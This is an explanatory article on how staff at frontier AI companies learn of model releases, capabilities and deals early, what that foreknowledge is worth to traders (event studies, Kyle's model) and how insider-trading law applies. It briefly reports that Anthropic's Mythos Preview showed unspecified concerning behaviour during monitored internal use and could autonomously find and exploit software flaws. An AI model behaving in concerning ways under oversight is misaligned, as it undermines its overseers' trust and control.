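# Foreknowledge of AI progress as a financial and political advantage for people inside AI companies

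## What people inside AI companies learn before everyone else

Foreknowledge of AI progress is knowledge of a coming AI capability, product release, business deal or research finding before it is public. Most of it originates in a few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the best known. The insiders who have this knowledge are the companies' staff, executives and directors, as well as outsiders told in confidence, such as safety testers and some business partners. Lead time is how long an insider knows a fact before the public does.

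Knowing about a new AI model a few weeks early can be an advantage, because the model can move share prices and lawmakers base rules partly on what they believe the technology can do. The size of the advantage depends on what insiders learn and how early, which depends on how companies make a model.

### From training run to release

A large language model starts with pretraining, in which the developer feeds an enormous quantity of text through a neural network, running on thousands of specialised chips, until the network is good at predicting what comes next. In post-training, the developer turns that predictor into an assistant using examples, human feedback and reinforcement learning (practice on tasks, with a reward for success). Engineers save copies of the model along the way, called snapshots or checkpoints, and test them. So people learn about a new model gradually, starting with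 the researchers who watch the training run.

One well-documented recent case is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic opened an early version to staff on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model on 7 April and gave it only to a small number of partners, for cyber defence. Anthropic's system card, the report on tests and risks published alongside the model, describes early signs during training that the model would have very strong general capabilities. These signs worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour internal review of the model's alignment (roughly, whether it would act as its makers intend) before letting staff use it widely.

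Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model that it has not released. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) lists the work such models do: AI research, engineering, generating training data and evaluating other models. Its definition also includes released models that do the same jobs inside the company. Staff who use a model every day learn things about it that test scores don't show. For example, Anthropic disclosed a mean fourfold productivity gain among staff who used Mythos. But Mythos reached the ceiling on many of Anthropic's most objective tests, so the company relied on performance trends and on users' impressions, which it describes as subjective and "not necessarily reliable".

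Outsiders know little about the models AI companies use internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, points out that the public learns about the capabilities of released models at release or shortly after, and that it is unclear whether developers assess their internal models in the same way. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that internal use affects later releases, because a company that uses its best model for AI research is already determining which products will exist later, and when. Someone who knows which models a developer uses internally therefore also knows a little about the product after next. Policymakers face an information asymmetry, in which companies know facts relevant to a decision that policymakers do not. Charnock and colleagues think this asymmetry persists even though California and the EU now require some reporting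 on internal use.

Outside testers usually get access to a model only shortly before its release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* compiles the public record, but an AI model did the research and a person only spot-checked it, so individual entries may be wrong. It lists the evaluation group METR as first getting access to OpenAI's GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before release, apparently the longest documented window among recent models. Britain's AI Security Institute had three working days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before the launch in February 2026, and its US counterpart had a week. Some business partners get at least as much time. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had more than 70 experts attacking versions of GPT-5 for several weeks, and Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) reports that a group of employees at the chip maker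 Nvidia had tested GPT-5.5 for several weeks before its release.

Executives receive all of these kinds of information. At Anthropic, subject experts write up their findings, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision about what the results mean for the company's risk assessment. Directors probably hear less about test scores and more about financings and large contracts, since boards normally approve those.

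### Five kinds of foreknowledge

People inside AI companies can learn early about release dates, the measured abilities of finished models, research results that show where progress is heading, commercial deals, and safety or security findings. How far ahead of the public they learn these things varies a good deal.

People inside AI companies tend to know release dates weeks in advance. In March 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in a memo that the company had finished pretraining a model codenamed Spud and expected to have a "very strong model" within "a few weeks". OpenAI released it as GPT-5.5 on 23 April, so employees had about a month's notice. The public had much the same notice because the memo leaked to The Information, and other outlets such as The Decoder followed its report (*OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*).

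The dates when insiders and the public learned of a model's measured abilities are unusually clear for Mythos. Anthropic's staff could use the model from 24 February, and the public saw the results six weeks later, on 7 April. In that time the company's testers found what Anthropic calls a striking leap in cyber capabilities, including the ability to discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help.

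The research example comes from theoretical computer science. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two points of a network. For decades nobody had improved more than slightly on the textbook methods, and theorists had built a large body of work on the hypotheses that nobody could. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses. It lowered the exponent in the running time from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for all-pairs shortest paths.

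The algorithm came from an unreleased Anthropic model. An employee who was using it on open problems in cryptography had asked it to verify and improve some constructions whose security depends on a related problem being hard. The model instead found a faster way to solve that problem, in a session of 16 million output tokens (the word fragments a model writes in) with no human input. Anthropic shared the algorithm with the two academics in September 2026 under a confidentiality agreement, and their paper appeared in October. The academics therefore knew about the algorithm a few weeks before the public did. Anthropic's own staff knew earlier still, though how much earlier is unclear from the paper's acknowledgements.

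It is hardest to tell how early insiders know about commercial deals, because negotiators rarely publish their timetables. The closest example in the Spud story is a product decision, OpenAI's choice to shut down its video app Sora, partly to free computing capacity for the new model. The Decoder reported this together with the memo. People involved in that decision knew about the shutdown before Sora's users and competitors did, but how long before is not public.

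Security findings are unusual because companies deliberately keep some details secret even after announcing them. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Mythos found "thousands" of high-severity vulnerabilities in about a month of tests, including a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, and that 99 percent of the vulnerabilities were still unfixed when Anthropic announced them. Only a small circle knew where most of them were, even after the public learned they existed. Staff also saw the model's most concerning behaviour first, some time before the April publication. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes Anthropic's admission that this behaviour surfaced only in monitored internal use, after the 24-hour review.

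### When early knowledge becomes an advantage

A fact gives its holder an advantage only if it matters to a decision, such as what to pay for a share or whether to vote for a bill. Other people must not already know it or have guessed it, and the holder must be able to act before they find out.

Spud easily met the first condition. On 7 April 2026, sixteen days before the release, the columnist Parmy Olson wrote in *OpenAI Is Ignoring a Secret Weapon for its IPO* that everything was riding on the model for OpenAI. The company had just closed a $122 billion funding round at a valuation of $852 billion and was preparing to list its shares. Spud met the second condition less well, because a columnist was already writing about it by codename. The exact release day and, more importantly, how good the model was remained private.

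The algorithm in the 3SUM result has almost no commercial value. On a list of a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves less than 2 percent of the steps, before counting any overhead. But an investor or a minister might be interested to know that an unreleased model had settled a famous question by itself while working on something else. Two people who read the same proof in September could therefore have gained very different foreknowledge, depending on whether they were thinking about shortest paths or about the model.

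Most foreknowledge probably goes unused because the people who have it can't act on it. An employee of a privately held company can't simply buy more of its shares, and a tester with a week's access is bound by a confidentiality agreement and busy testing. The amount of notice needed also varies. A trade takes seconds, so a day is enough, but shaping a bill takes months, and a committee may not meet within six weeks. Some ways of acting are also illegal. A researcher who forecasts well because of long experience in training models can lawfully trade on that expertise, but may be breaking the law by trading on the date in a confidential memo.

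### How large the edge is

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, made one of the few attempts to quantify the value of inside information in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, written after the Mythos announcement. He compares having a job at a frontier developer, with the private information that comes with it, to having a crystal ball that shows him everything he would know some months from now. His median guess is that the two would be equally useful if the crystal ball showed him 2.5 months ahead. Company staff he asked gave a similar median, though he did not run a proper survey and says he isn't very sure of the figure.

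The number is small partly because Shlegeris already talks to company researchers all the time and hears the rumours. The same job would teach an ordinary reader of the news a good deal more. A job at one company also reveals little about the others, and developers keep some projects closed to most of their own staff. He thinks a technical employee knows enough to close more than half of the gap between a well-connected outsider and the chief executive.

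In his view, the job mainly teaches insiders how safety work is going: how developers train a model's character, which alignment problems keep turning up, and how colleagues react to bad news. To a lesser extent, it gives them early knowledge of capabilities. They used to have this knowledge many months before the public. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for some ten months until September 2024. Competition has since shortened these intervals. Goldman (2026) noted in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates* that GPT-5.5 came only six weeks after GPT-5.4. At that pace, 2.5 months of foresight would still span almost two releases, so it has some value. Insiders also misjudge their own products. The reception of ChatGPT seems to have surprised even the people who built it.

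Technical secrets come last on Shlegeris's list. Companies have had some, such as the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide computing power between a bigger model and more data. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew these laws before Google's DeepMind published them. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. If secrets gave companies a lasting lead, the gap would presumably be wider. This inference is somewhat uncertain, because developers of open models may train on the outputs of closed ones and so copy an ability without learning the technique behind it.

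Some readers thought the essay understated how much insiders learn. One argued that people in a lab work on an idea for years before the lab knows whether it will succeed, and that seeing which ideas they pick is a far better signal than public chatter. Another said that people learn less from reading internal documents than from running their own experiments, which only staff can do at that scale. A counterargument was that employees who are sure their company holds the secret to some capability may stop paying attention to outside research.

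The 2.5-month figure doesn't measure how valuable inside information is to somebody seeking money or influence, because Shlegeris was valuing information by how much it helps to make AI go well. Most of what he would like to know, such as the details of character training, has no obvious price. A release date, which is of little use to a safety researcher, could be worth a lot to a trader for two days.

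He expects the edge to shrink in the near term and then perhaps grow a great deal, because a company whose models sped up its own research enough to put it solidly ahead would be under less pressure to release them. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question also thought that companies would keep models capable of AI research to themselves, while a fifth thought that companies would deploy them publicly. One participant predicted that developers would hold back the full model and sell cheaper ones trained to imitate it.

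If private information is valuable, people who have it should forecast better than people who don't. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, did something close to a test of this in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). In October 2026 he scored 18 months of predictions by several groups, himself included. The general public and superforecasters, who have outstanding records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic. A reader who assumed that what they promised in six months would take six to eighteen would have forecast fairly well, though some misses were large.

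| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd, more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, as METR measures it | 3 hours (most forecasters); 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
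| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He had estimated a 7 percent chance of such a solution by the end of 2027.

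The scores don't show that leaders rank highest because they see unreleased models. Chief executives have reasons to sound bullish whatever they have seen, since they are raising money and hiring, and the most bullish group would have scored well in any case because progress beat nearly everyone's expectations in this period. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the World Economic Forum that by 2026 or 2027 AI systems would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things", a remark that Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasted with much slower expert forecasts. The remark alone doesn't show how much he was drawing on private test results and how much on temperament. The groups also differ in expertise as well as in access to confidential information, and because the questions from these 18 months are closely related, they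 amount to fewer independent trials than the number of rows suggests.

Other reviews of past forecasts also show mixed results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was mostly close. It was 40 percent for FrontierMath, where the actual score was 40.7 percent, although forecasters underestimated the score on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, by 20 points. People who expected rapid progress could also overestimate it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own scenario of very rapid progress and estimated that the actual pace was about 65 percent of what they had predicted, later revised to about 75 percent. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI until 2024, so his inside knowledge was a year old when the scenario came out.

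A fairer test would put the same dated questions to company staff and equally expert outsiders shortly before a release. Todd's account of his own errors suggests that the outsiders might do fairly well. He had been unsure whether the faster trend since 2024 would last. He had also misread how benchmark scores climb, treating a rise from 2 to 4 percent as small, though on the underlying curve it is as large as a rise from 10 to 20 percent. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, which didn't require confidential information, and his forecasts became more accurate.

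## What advance knowledge of an AI release is worth to a trader

A trader who learns of an AI release early can gain only if prices move when the public learns of it. Share prices move every day for many reasons, so economists isolate the effect of one piece of news with an event study, which compares a share's price change around an announcement with the change that would probably have happened without it.

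### How an event study works

The researcher first chooses the day of the event, day 0, and a window of trading days around it. A window of [0,+1] covers day 0 and the next trading day, and [−1,+1] adds the day before. The researcher then takes an earlier period, usually several months long, and fits a line that relates the share's daily returns to those of the whole market:

expected return = a + b × market return

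The slope b is how far the share usually moves when the market moves by 1 percent, and a is the share's usual return on a day when the market is flat. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. Suppose a is zero and b is 1.2. If the market rises 1 percent on the day of a release and the share rises 4 percent, the line gives an expected return of 1.2 percent, so the abnormal return is 2.8 percent. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns for every day in the window.

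A single event proves little, since other news may have arrived on the same day. Researchers therefore average the returns over many events and divide the average by its standard error, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, to get a t-statistic. If releases had no effect, the t-statistic would be further than about 2 from zero only one time in 20, so by convention researchers call a result that far from zero significant. Many studies also subtract the returns typical of certain kinds of share, such as shares in small companies or shares that have recently done well (the "momentum" effect), in case the shares in the study are of that kind.

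The choice of window also matters to a trader because the return for day 0 is measured from the previous day's closing price. Only someone who bought before that close earns all of it, while someone who buys after reading the news earns only the part that comes after their purchase.

### Shares that move with AI use

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, studied 65 model releases between March 2024 and March 2026. They began by ranking US shares by how closely they move with AI use. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to more than 400 models, gave them records covering 380 trillion tokens. From these they built a weekly index of growth in AI use, and measured how strongly each share had moved with the index over the previous 13 weeks. For each release, they then calculated the return from buying the most exposed fifth of shares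 and selling short the least exposed fifth. (A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back for less.)

Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI made 29 of the releases. From release day to the fifth trading day after it, the exposed shares beat the others by 1.73 percent on average. Adjusting for momentum and five other common factors cuts this to 0.93 percent, with a t-statistic of 1.80, a little short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. For the 36 releases by other companies, such as xAI and Mistral, the adjusted figure was 0.25 percent, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

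Twenty-nine events is a small sample. Borri and colleagues used three windows and several sets of adjustments, and none of the nine frontier estimates that adjust for three or more factors reaches the conventional threshold for statistical significance. A t-statistic of 1.80 from 29 events also implies that the results of single releases typically differed from the 0.93 percent average by almost 3 percentage points. If those results were roughly normally distributed, someone who knew only the release dates would have lost money on more than a third of the releases.

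That person would also have needed to pick the right shares, which was not easy. Among S&P 500 companies, the advertising-software company AppLovin had the most positive exposure, the chip maker AMD had one of the most negative, and the average for high-technology companies was close to zero. Someone who knew a release date and bought shares in the companies that seemed most closely tied to AI might well have earned nothing.

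The windows also overlap. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and Google released Gemini 1.5 Flash the next day, so their six-day windows share five days. The average counts them as two events, but they provide little more evidence than one.

Exposed shares also began to rise before the frontier releases. The gap widened by about 0.4 percentage points before adjustment on the day before a release, and by roughly as much on each of the next two days. Measured from five days before a release, it reached about 3.5 percent ten days after. Leaks, public anticipation or trading by insiders might explain the early rise. Some of the rise is unrelated to releases, because the same strategy earned 0.34 percent a week in weeks without a frontier release, which would be about 1.1 points over those 16 trading days. If leaks explain part of the early rise, a window that starts on day 0 understates what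 the news was worth to someone who knew a week ahead, though it may be about right for someone who heard only the night before.

### Bonds and the difference between open and closed models

Traders could also use foreknowledge in the market for government bonds. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price, so yields fall when prices rise. In 2025, the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term yields fell around major AI releases. Almost all of these releases were of closed models, whose developers keep the weights secret. In theory, news that AI will make everyone much richer should instead raise long-term yields, because people who expect to be rich have less reason to save.

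*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) repeated the exercise with open-weight models added. It followed yields on 30-year US Treasury bonds from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after, for 24 closed and 23 open releases from late 2022 to 2025. Yields fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. When the two were pooled, the effect was close to zero. At a yield of 4.25 percent, a fall of 0.15 points raises the price of a new 30-year bond by about 2.5 percent.

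Overlap is a much bigger problem here than in the share study. Forty-seven windows of 31 days come to more than 1,400 trading days, and the whole period has only about 700, so a typical day falls inside two windows. Björkegren estimated all the releases jointly to deal with this, which works if their effects add up. He also ran placebo tests on 5,000 random sets of dates to see how often chance would produce the same pattern. The difference between open and closed releases and the fall around closed ones both held up well. The rise around open releases was harder to tell from the ordinary trend. With shorter windows of five days on either side, the difference between open and closed releases shrank.

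It's hard to see how an insider could have made money from this at the time. Björkegren can't explain why a model's licence should matter to the bond market. He suggests, among other things, that open models lead more companies to borrow and invest, but he accepts that release dates may have coincided with other news. A trader who knew the exact date of a release in 2024 would have had no good reason to expect yields to fall rather than rise. Information also leaked before releases. Yields began to move about seven trading days ahead, and Björkegren notes that hints about how much GPT-5 would improve on earlier models had been coming out for months. His results for shares, including Nvidia and Microsoft, were too noisy to support a conclusion.

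### Service companies and Anthropic's announcements

Shares of companies that a new AI tool might replace tend to react more strongly. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, looked at 31 companies around three dates in early 2026. Eight, including IBM and Accenture, earn money from maintaining or modernising old computer systems, many written in the programming language COBOL. Another 16 are banks, insurers and payment companies that may depend on such systems. The last seven are software and infrastructure companies, whose average return Gong used in place of the market return.

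| Event | Service vendors, [−1,+1] | Financial users, [−1,+1] |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January: Anthropic webinar on using Claude Code in service work | −2.22% | −0.97% |
| 24 February: reaction to Anthropic's material on modernising COBOL | −6.39% | −2.61% |
| 5 March: Anthropic report on AI and the labour market | −0.04% | −3.06% |

About 5.5 points of the 6.39 percent fall came on Monday 23 February, the day before Gong's day 0, because the vendors lost just 0.92 percent over the window [0,+1]. CNBC covered the story on the 23rd, so the earlier fall was probably not due to a leak. Gong did not treat that date as a separate event because it overlapped with the next day's. A trader who shorted the vendors at the close on Friday 20 February would have gained about seven times as much, relative to the comparison group, as one who shorted them at Monday's close.

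The numbers are less certain than they look, and Gong presents them as exploratory. The standard error of 1.4 points is probably too small, because eight companies reacting to the same news on the same day are not eight independent observations. The comparison group is also a problem, because it includes software companies whose own shares were swinging on AI news. On 24 February, for example, Anthropic announced integrations with Salesforce and Intuit, both of which are in the group, and software shares jumped. The jump made every other company's abnormal return look worse.

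### The software sell-off of early 2026

On Friday 30 January 2026, Anthropic released plug-ins that adapted Claude Cowork, its workplace assistant, to legal, sales, marketing and data-analysis work. Some investors blamed the tool for a sharp fall in data analytics and software stocks the following Tuesday, Reuters reported (*Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks*, 2026). Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, and LegalZoom each lost more than 15 percent that day (Zahn, *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week*, 2026). By Thursday the S&P 500 software and services index had fallen for seven sessions in a row. Singh and Ahmed, writing for Reuters, put its loss since 28 January at about $1 trillion. Struta (2026), of S&P Global, found that a broader index of North American software shares was down more than 20 percent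 for the year to 6 February, while the S&P 500 was flat.

The plug-ins can't explain all of this, since the seven-day slide began two days before Anthropic released them. Several software companies had just reported disappointing results, and Microsoft had lost $357 billion of market value in one day (Advisor Perspectives, 2026). Fortune (2026) linked a one-session loss of $300 billion to an earnings call on which Palantir's executives argued that AI now writes and manages business software well enough to make many suppliers irrelevant. The falling prices then led other people to sell, as a market professional explained in another Fortune article (2026). The same article reported that more than $17.7 billion of loans to US technology companies had dropped to distressed prices in four weeks.

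An Anthropic employee who knew about the plug-ins in mid-January and shorted Thomson Reuters could have made a lot of money by that Tuesday. But so could someone who read the public announcement on Friday and shorted the stock on Monday, because the record one-day fall came two trading days after the release. Both would have had to guess correctly which companies investors would worry about.

They also needed to close their positions in time. By 6 October, US software shares had reached their highest level of the year (Sunil, 2026, *US software stocks hit 2026 highs as AI disruption fears fade*). A week later, Ehsan reported that one software fund had risen 41 percent since April (2026, *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April*). A trader who took the February fall as proof that AI would destroy these companies, and stayed short, could have lost more than they had made.

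### How much an informed trader can take: Kyle's model

Event studies measure how far prices move, but they don't show how much an insider can earn from the move, because the insider's own orders push the price towards its new level before the news is out. In *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, Kyle (1985) worked out how an insider should trade given this effect, and how much profit is left.

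His model has three kinds of trader. One insider knows exactly what a share will be worth. Noise traders buy and sell at random, for example because they need cash. Market makers fill everyone's orders and set the price. They see only the total order, so they can't tell the insider's part from the rest, and competition among them holds their average profit at zero. The simplest version has a single round of trading and uses these symbols:

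- v is the value of the share once the news is public, and p0 is the price beforehand, which is also the average of what v might be.
- σv is the standard deviation of v, roughly the size of a typical surprise in dollars a share.
- u is the net number of shares that noise traders order. It is negative when they sell, averages zero and has a standard deviation of σu.
- x is the insider's order, y = x + u is the total order, and p is the price at which everyone trades.
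- β is the number of shares the insider orders for each dollar of difference between v and p0.
- λ is the number of dollars by which the price rises for each extra share in the total order.

Both v and u follow normal distributions and are independent of each other. The solution is

x = β(v − p0) and p = p0 + λy, where β = σu/σv and λ = σv/(2σu).

Noise orders average zero, so an insider who orders x shares expects to pay p0 + λx a share and make a profit of (v − p0 − λx)x. A bigger order earns the margin on more shares but shrinks the margin. Profit is highest when x = (v − p0)/(2λ), so β = 1/(2λ). Market makers set the price at their best estimate of v given the total order, y. With normal distributions, this estimate rises linearly with y, and its slope is λ = βσv²/(β²σv² + σu²). Solving the two equations together gives the values of β and λ above. The insider's expected profit for a particular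 v is (v − p0)²/(4λ), which averages σuσv/2 over all possible values of v.

Suppose that σv is $10 a share and σu is 1 million shares. Then β is 100,000 shares per dollar, and each extra million shares in the total order raises the price by $5. If the share trades at $100 and the insider knows it will be worth $110, the insider orders 1 million shares. On average the price rises to $105, halfway to the true value, and the insider earns $5 a share, or $5 million. The formula σuσv/2 gives the same figure for the average over all possible surprises. The profit in any one case depends on what the noise traders do. If they sell a million shares, the two orders cancel, the price stays at $100 and the insider makes $10 million. If they buy a million, the price rises to $110 and the insider makes nothing. Since market makers break even, the insider's average profit comes entirely from the noise traders.

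Measured reactions to AI releases give a rough idea of σv. If a $100 share typically moves about 1 percent on the news, σv is $1, and the insider in the example would expect to make $500,000. If the typical move were as large as Thomson Reuters' 15 percent fall, the expected profit would be $7.5 million.

Few employees can buy a million shares at $100 each. Someone with $100,000 to invest would buy 1,000 shares, raise the price by half a cent, and keep almost the whole $10 a share, for a profit of about $10,000. Most staff are therefore limited by how much money they have, not by their effect on the price. Options or loans could make the position larger, at the risk of much larger losses. These estimates don't address whether such trades are legal.

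Kyle also analysed trading over many rounds, where the insider spreads out the orders so that the information enters the price gradually. In the limit of continuous trading, the price reflects all of the information by the end. An insider can trade this patiently only if no one else knows the secret, which is rarely the case with a frontier model. If even two people trade on the same fact, each has a reason to trade quickly, before the other's orders move the price.

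### What erodes the gain

Kyle's insider knows exactly what the share will be worth, whereas people at an AI company know what their model can do but have to guess how investors will react. Investors can react differently to similar news. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compares two Chinese models that came close to the best American ones. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Nvidia fell 17.0 percent because investors took the model's low reported cost to mean that the world would need fewer chips. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, had no such cost advantage. Nvidia fell only 4.6 percent, while rival Chinese developers lost the most, with Zhipu AI falling 35.1 percent and MiniMax 17.1 percent. The S&P 500 lost 1.5 percent in both periods. A trader who shorted Nvidia before Kimi K3's release, expecting a repeat of R1,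 would have made much less than one who shorted those Chinese developers.

These figures are raw price changes, and Taboga doesn't try to isolate the part due to the models. Both periods came during an earnings season, and the second also overlapped with a wider fall in chip shares and renewed escalation of the war between the United States and Iran.

The chance of guessing the direction wrong sharply reduces a trader's expected gain. If a share will move 5 percent and the trader picks the right direction 60 percent of the time, the expected gain is 1 percent (0.6 × 5 minus 0.4 × 5) rather than 5 percent. The direction is easy to get wrong. In Gong's example, bank shares fell too, even though cheaper modernisation of old systems should, if anything, save banks money.

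It is also uncertain how quickly the market will react. Prices moved almost at once after Kimi K3's release, but they didn't move much until DeepSeek R1 had been public for four days, once data on its use and outside analyses had circulated. A trader who knew R1's release date in advance and expected a quick reaction might have closed the position too early. During those four days, anyone who understood what the model implied for chip demand could have made the same trade without private information.

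Leaks reduce the profit more predictably. In Kyle's model, the expected profit is proportional to σv, which measures only what the public doesn't know. If a leak reduces σv from $10 to $5 in the worked example, the expected profit drops from $5 million to $2.5 million. Press reports about Spud before GPT-5.5 came out probably had a similar effect.

Trading costs matter most for the small average effects. To earn the 0.93 percent that Borri and colleagues measured, a trader would need four sets of trades: buying and later selling the exposed shares, and selling short and later buying back the others. If each set cost 0.1 percent in commissions and the gap between buying and selling prices, the total would be 0.4 percentage points, more than two fifths of the gain. Short sellers also pay a fee to borrow shares.

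Finally, good news doesn't raise a price much if investors already expect it. Suppose a successful release this month would add $10 to the value of a share, and investors think it 90 percent likely. The price should already include about $9 of the gain. An insider who knows the release is on schedule can earn only the remaining $1 a share, before costs, while one who knows the company has postponed it can earn about $9 by selling short. At a company that everyone expects to keep releasing better models, the most valuable secret may therefore be that the next one is late or disappointing.

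## What insider-trading law covers when AI company staff trade shares

An employee who knows that the next model is late and sells shares before the public finds out may be committing a crime, depending on which company's shares they sell and what duties they owe to whom. No US statute defines insider trading, so courts have developed the offence case by case from the general ban on fraud in Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and in Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote under that Act. Knowing more than the other party to a trade isn't fraud in itself.

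*When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information*, by Michael, Griswold and colleagues, sets out what the government has to show in an insider-trading case. Someone must have bought or sold securities on the basis of material nonpublic information, meaning a fact not yet public that a reasonable investor would consider important. The trade must have breached a duty of trust or confidence, and the trader must have had a deceptive state of mind. An employee who hears good news and keeps the shares they already own hasn't traded, so the law generally doesn't apply to them.

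### Who owes a duty to whom

Vincent Chiarella worked for a New York printer that produced documents for takeover bids. The bidders left out the names of the companies they planned to buy, but he worked them out from other details, bought the companies' shares and made about $30,000 in 14 months. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in *Chiarella v. United States* (1980), holding that silence is fraud only when a person has a duty to disclose, and that Chiarella had no relationship with the shareholders who sold to him. Directors, executives and employees do have a duty to their own company's shareholders, so they must either disclose what they know or not trade the company's shares.

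That left outsiders with confidential information free to trade in the shares of companies they didn't work for. The Court closed much of this gap in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997). James O'Hagan was a partner in a law firm whose client, Grand Metropolitan, was planning a bid for the food company Pillsbury. He bought Pillsbury shares and options and made more than $4.3 million. He owed no duty to Pillsbury's shareholders, but the Court ruled that he had defrauded his firm and its client by secretly trading on their information. Lawyers call this misappropriation, which means trading on confidential information in breach of a duty to its source. Because the fraud lies in the secrecy, the Court accepted that a person who tells the source about the trade beforehand doesn't commit this offence, though the trade may break other laws.

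People who receive tips can also be liable. Raymond Dirks, a securities analyst, learned from a former officer of the insurance group Equity Funding that the company was a huge fraud. He investigated and told clients, who sold their shares before the scandal broke. In *Dirks v. SEC* (1983), the Court cleared him, holding that the recipient of a tip is liable only if the insider breached a duty by passing it on for personal benefit and the recipient knew or should have known this. Dirks's source wanted to expose the fraud and gained nothing. In *Salman v. United States* (2016), a Citigroup banker had given deal news to his brother, who passed it to Bassam Salman, a relative by marriage. The Court held that an insider who gives information to a relative or friend who will trade on it receives a personal benefit, even if no money changes hands.

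A researcher who tells a sibling about an unreleased model, expecting the sibling to trade, can be liable even if the researcher makes no money. Someone who accidentally overhears the same conversation and trades usually isn't liable. In 1984 a federal court cleared Barry Switzer, a college football coach who had bought shares after overhearing an executive at a track meet tell his wife about his company's plans, because the executive hadn't meant to tip anyone.

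### When a fact is important enough

Much of what staff at an AI company know early concerns events that may not happen. The Supreme Court addressed such events in *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), a case about a manufacturer that had publicly denied merger talks that were under way. Courts weigh both how likely the event is and how much it would matter to the company.

Suppose a developer's share will be worth $100 if its next model comes out on time and $80 if a failed training run delays it by six months. Investors put the chance of a delay at 5 percent, so the price is $99 (0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 80). An engineer then sees test results that raise the chance to 25 percent. If investors knew, the price would be $95, so the results are worth $4 a share. The results are probably material even though the model will probably come out on time. If they had raised the chance only to 6 percent, they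 would be worth 20 cents a share, and the engineer could fairly argue that they were immaterial. The Court set no threshold. Judges look at evidence such as how analysts discussed the subject and how far the price moved once the news was out, rather than doing this calculation.

Courts disagree about what trading "on the basis of" information means. Michael and colleagues note that some require proof that the trader used the information, while others require only that the trader knowingly had it. Under the SEC's Rule 10b5-1, being aware of the information is enough. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, required proof of use in a 1998 criminal case. Criminal penalties include up to 20 years in prison, and a civil court can order a trader to pay up to three times the profit made or the loss avoided.

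### The European rule

The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, in force since 2016, bases its ban on the information a person has instead of on a relationship. Inside information is precise, isn't public, relates directly or indirectly to a company or its securities, and would probably move the price significantly if it came out. Staff, directors and shareholders who have such information because of their position may not trade on it. The ban also covers anyone else who knows, or ought to know, that it is inside information, so Switzer could well have lost in Europe.

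European law also treats uncertain events differently from US law. In *Geltl v. Daimler* (2012), decided under an earlier directive with a very similar definition, the EU's Court of Justice held that a future event can count as inside information only if it has a realistic prospect of happening, however large its effect would be. An employee who knows of a 2 percent chance of a catastrophe at the company might therefore have material information in the United States but not inside information in the EU. In *Lafonta* (2015), the same court held that information can be precise even if its holder can't tell which way the price will go, as is often the case with AI releases.

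The Regulation covers securities that trade on European venues, wherever the trader is. A San Francisco engineer who trades shares in SAP, the German software company, has to comply with it.

### Selling the employer's own shares
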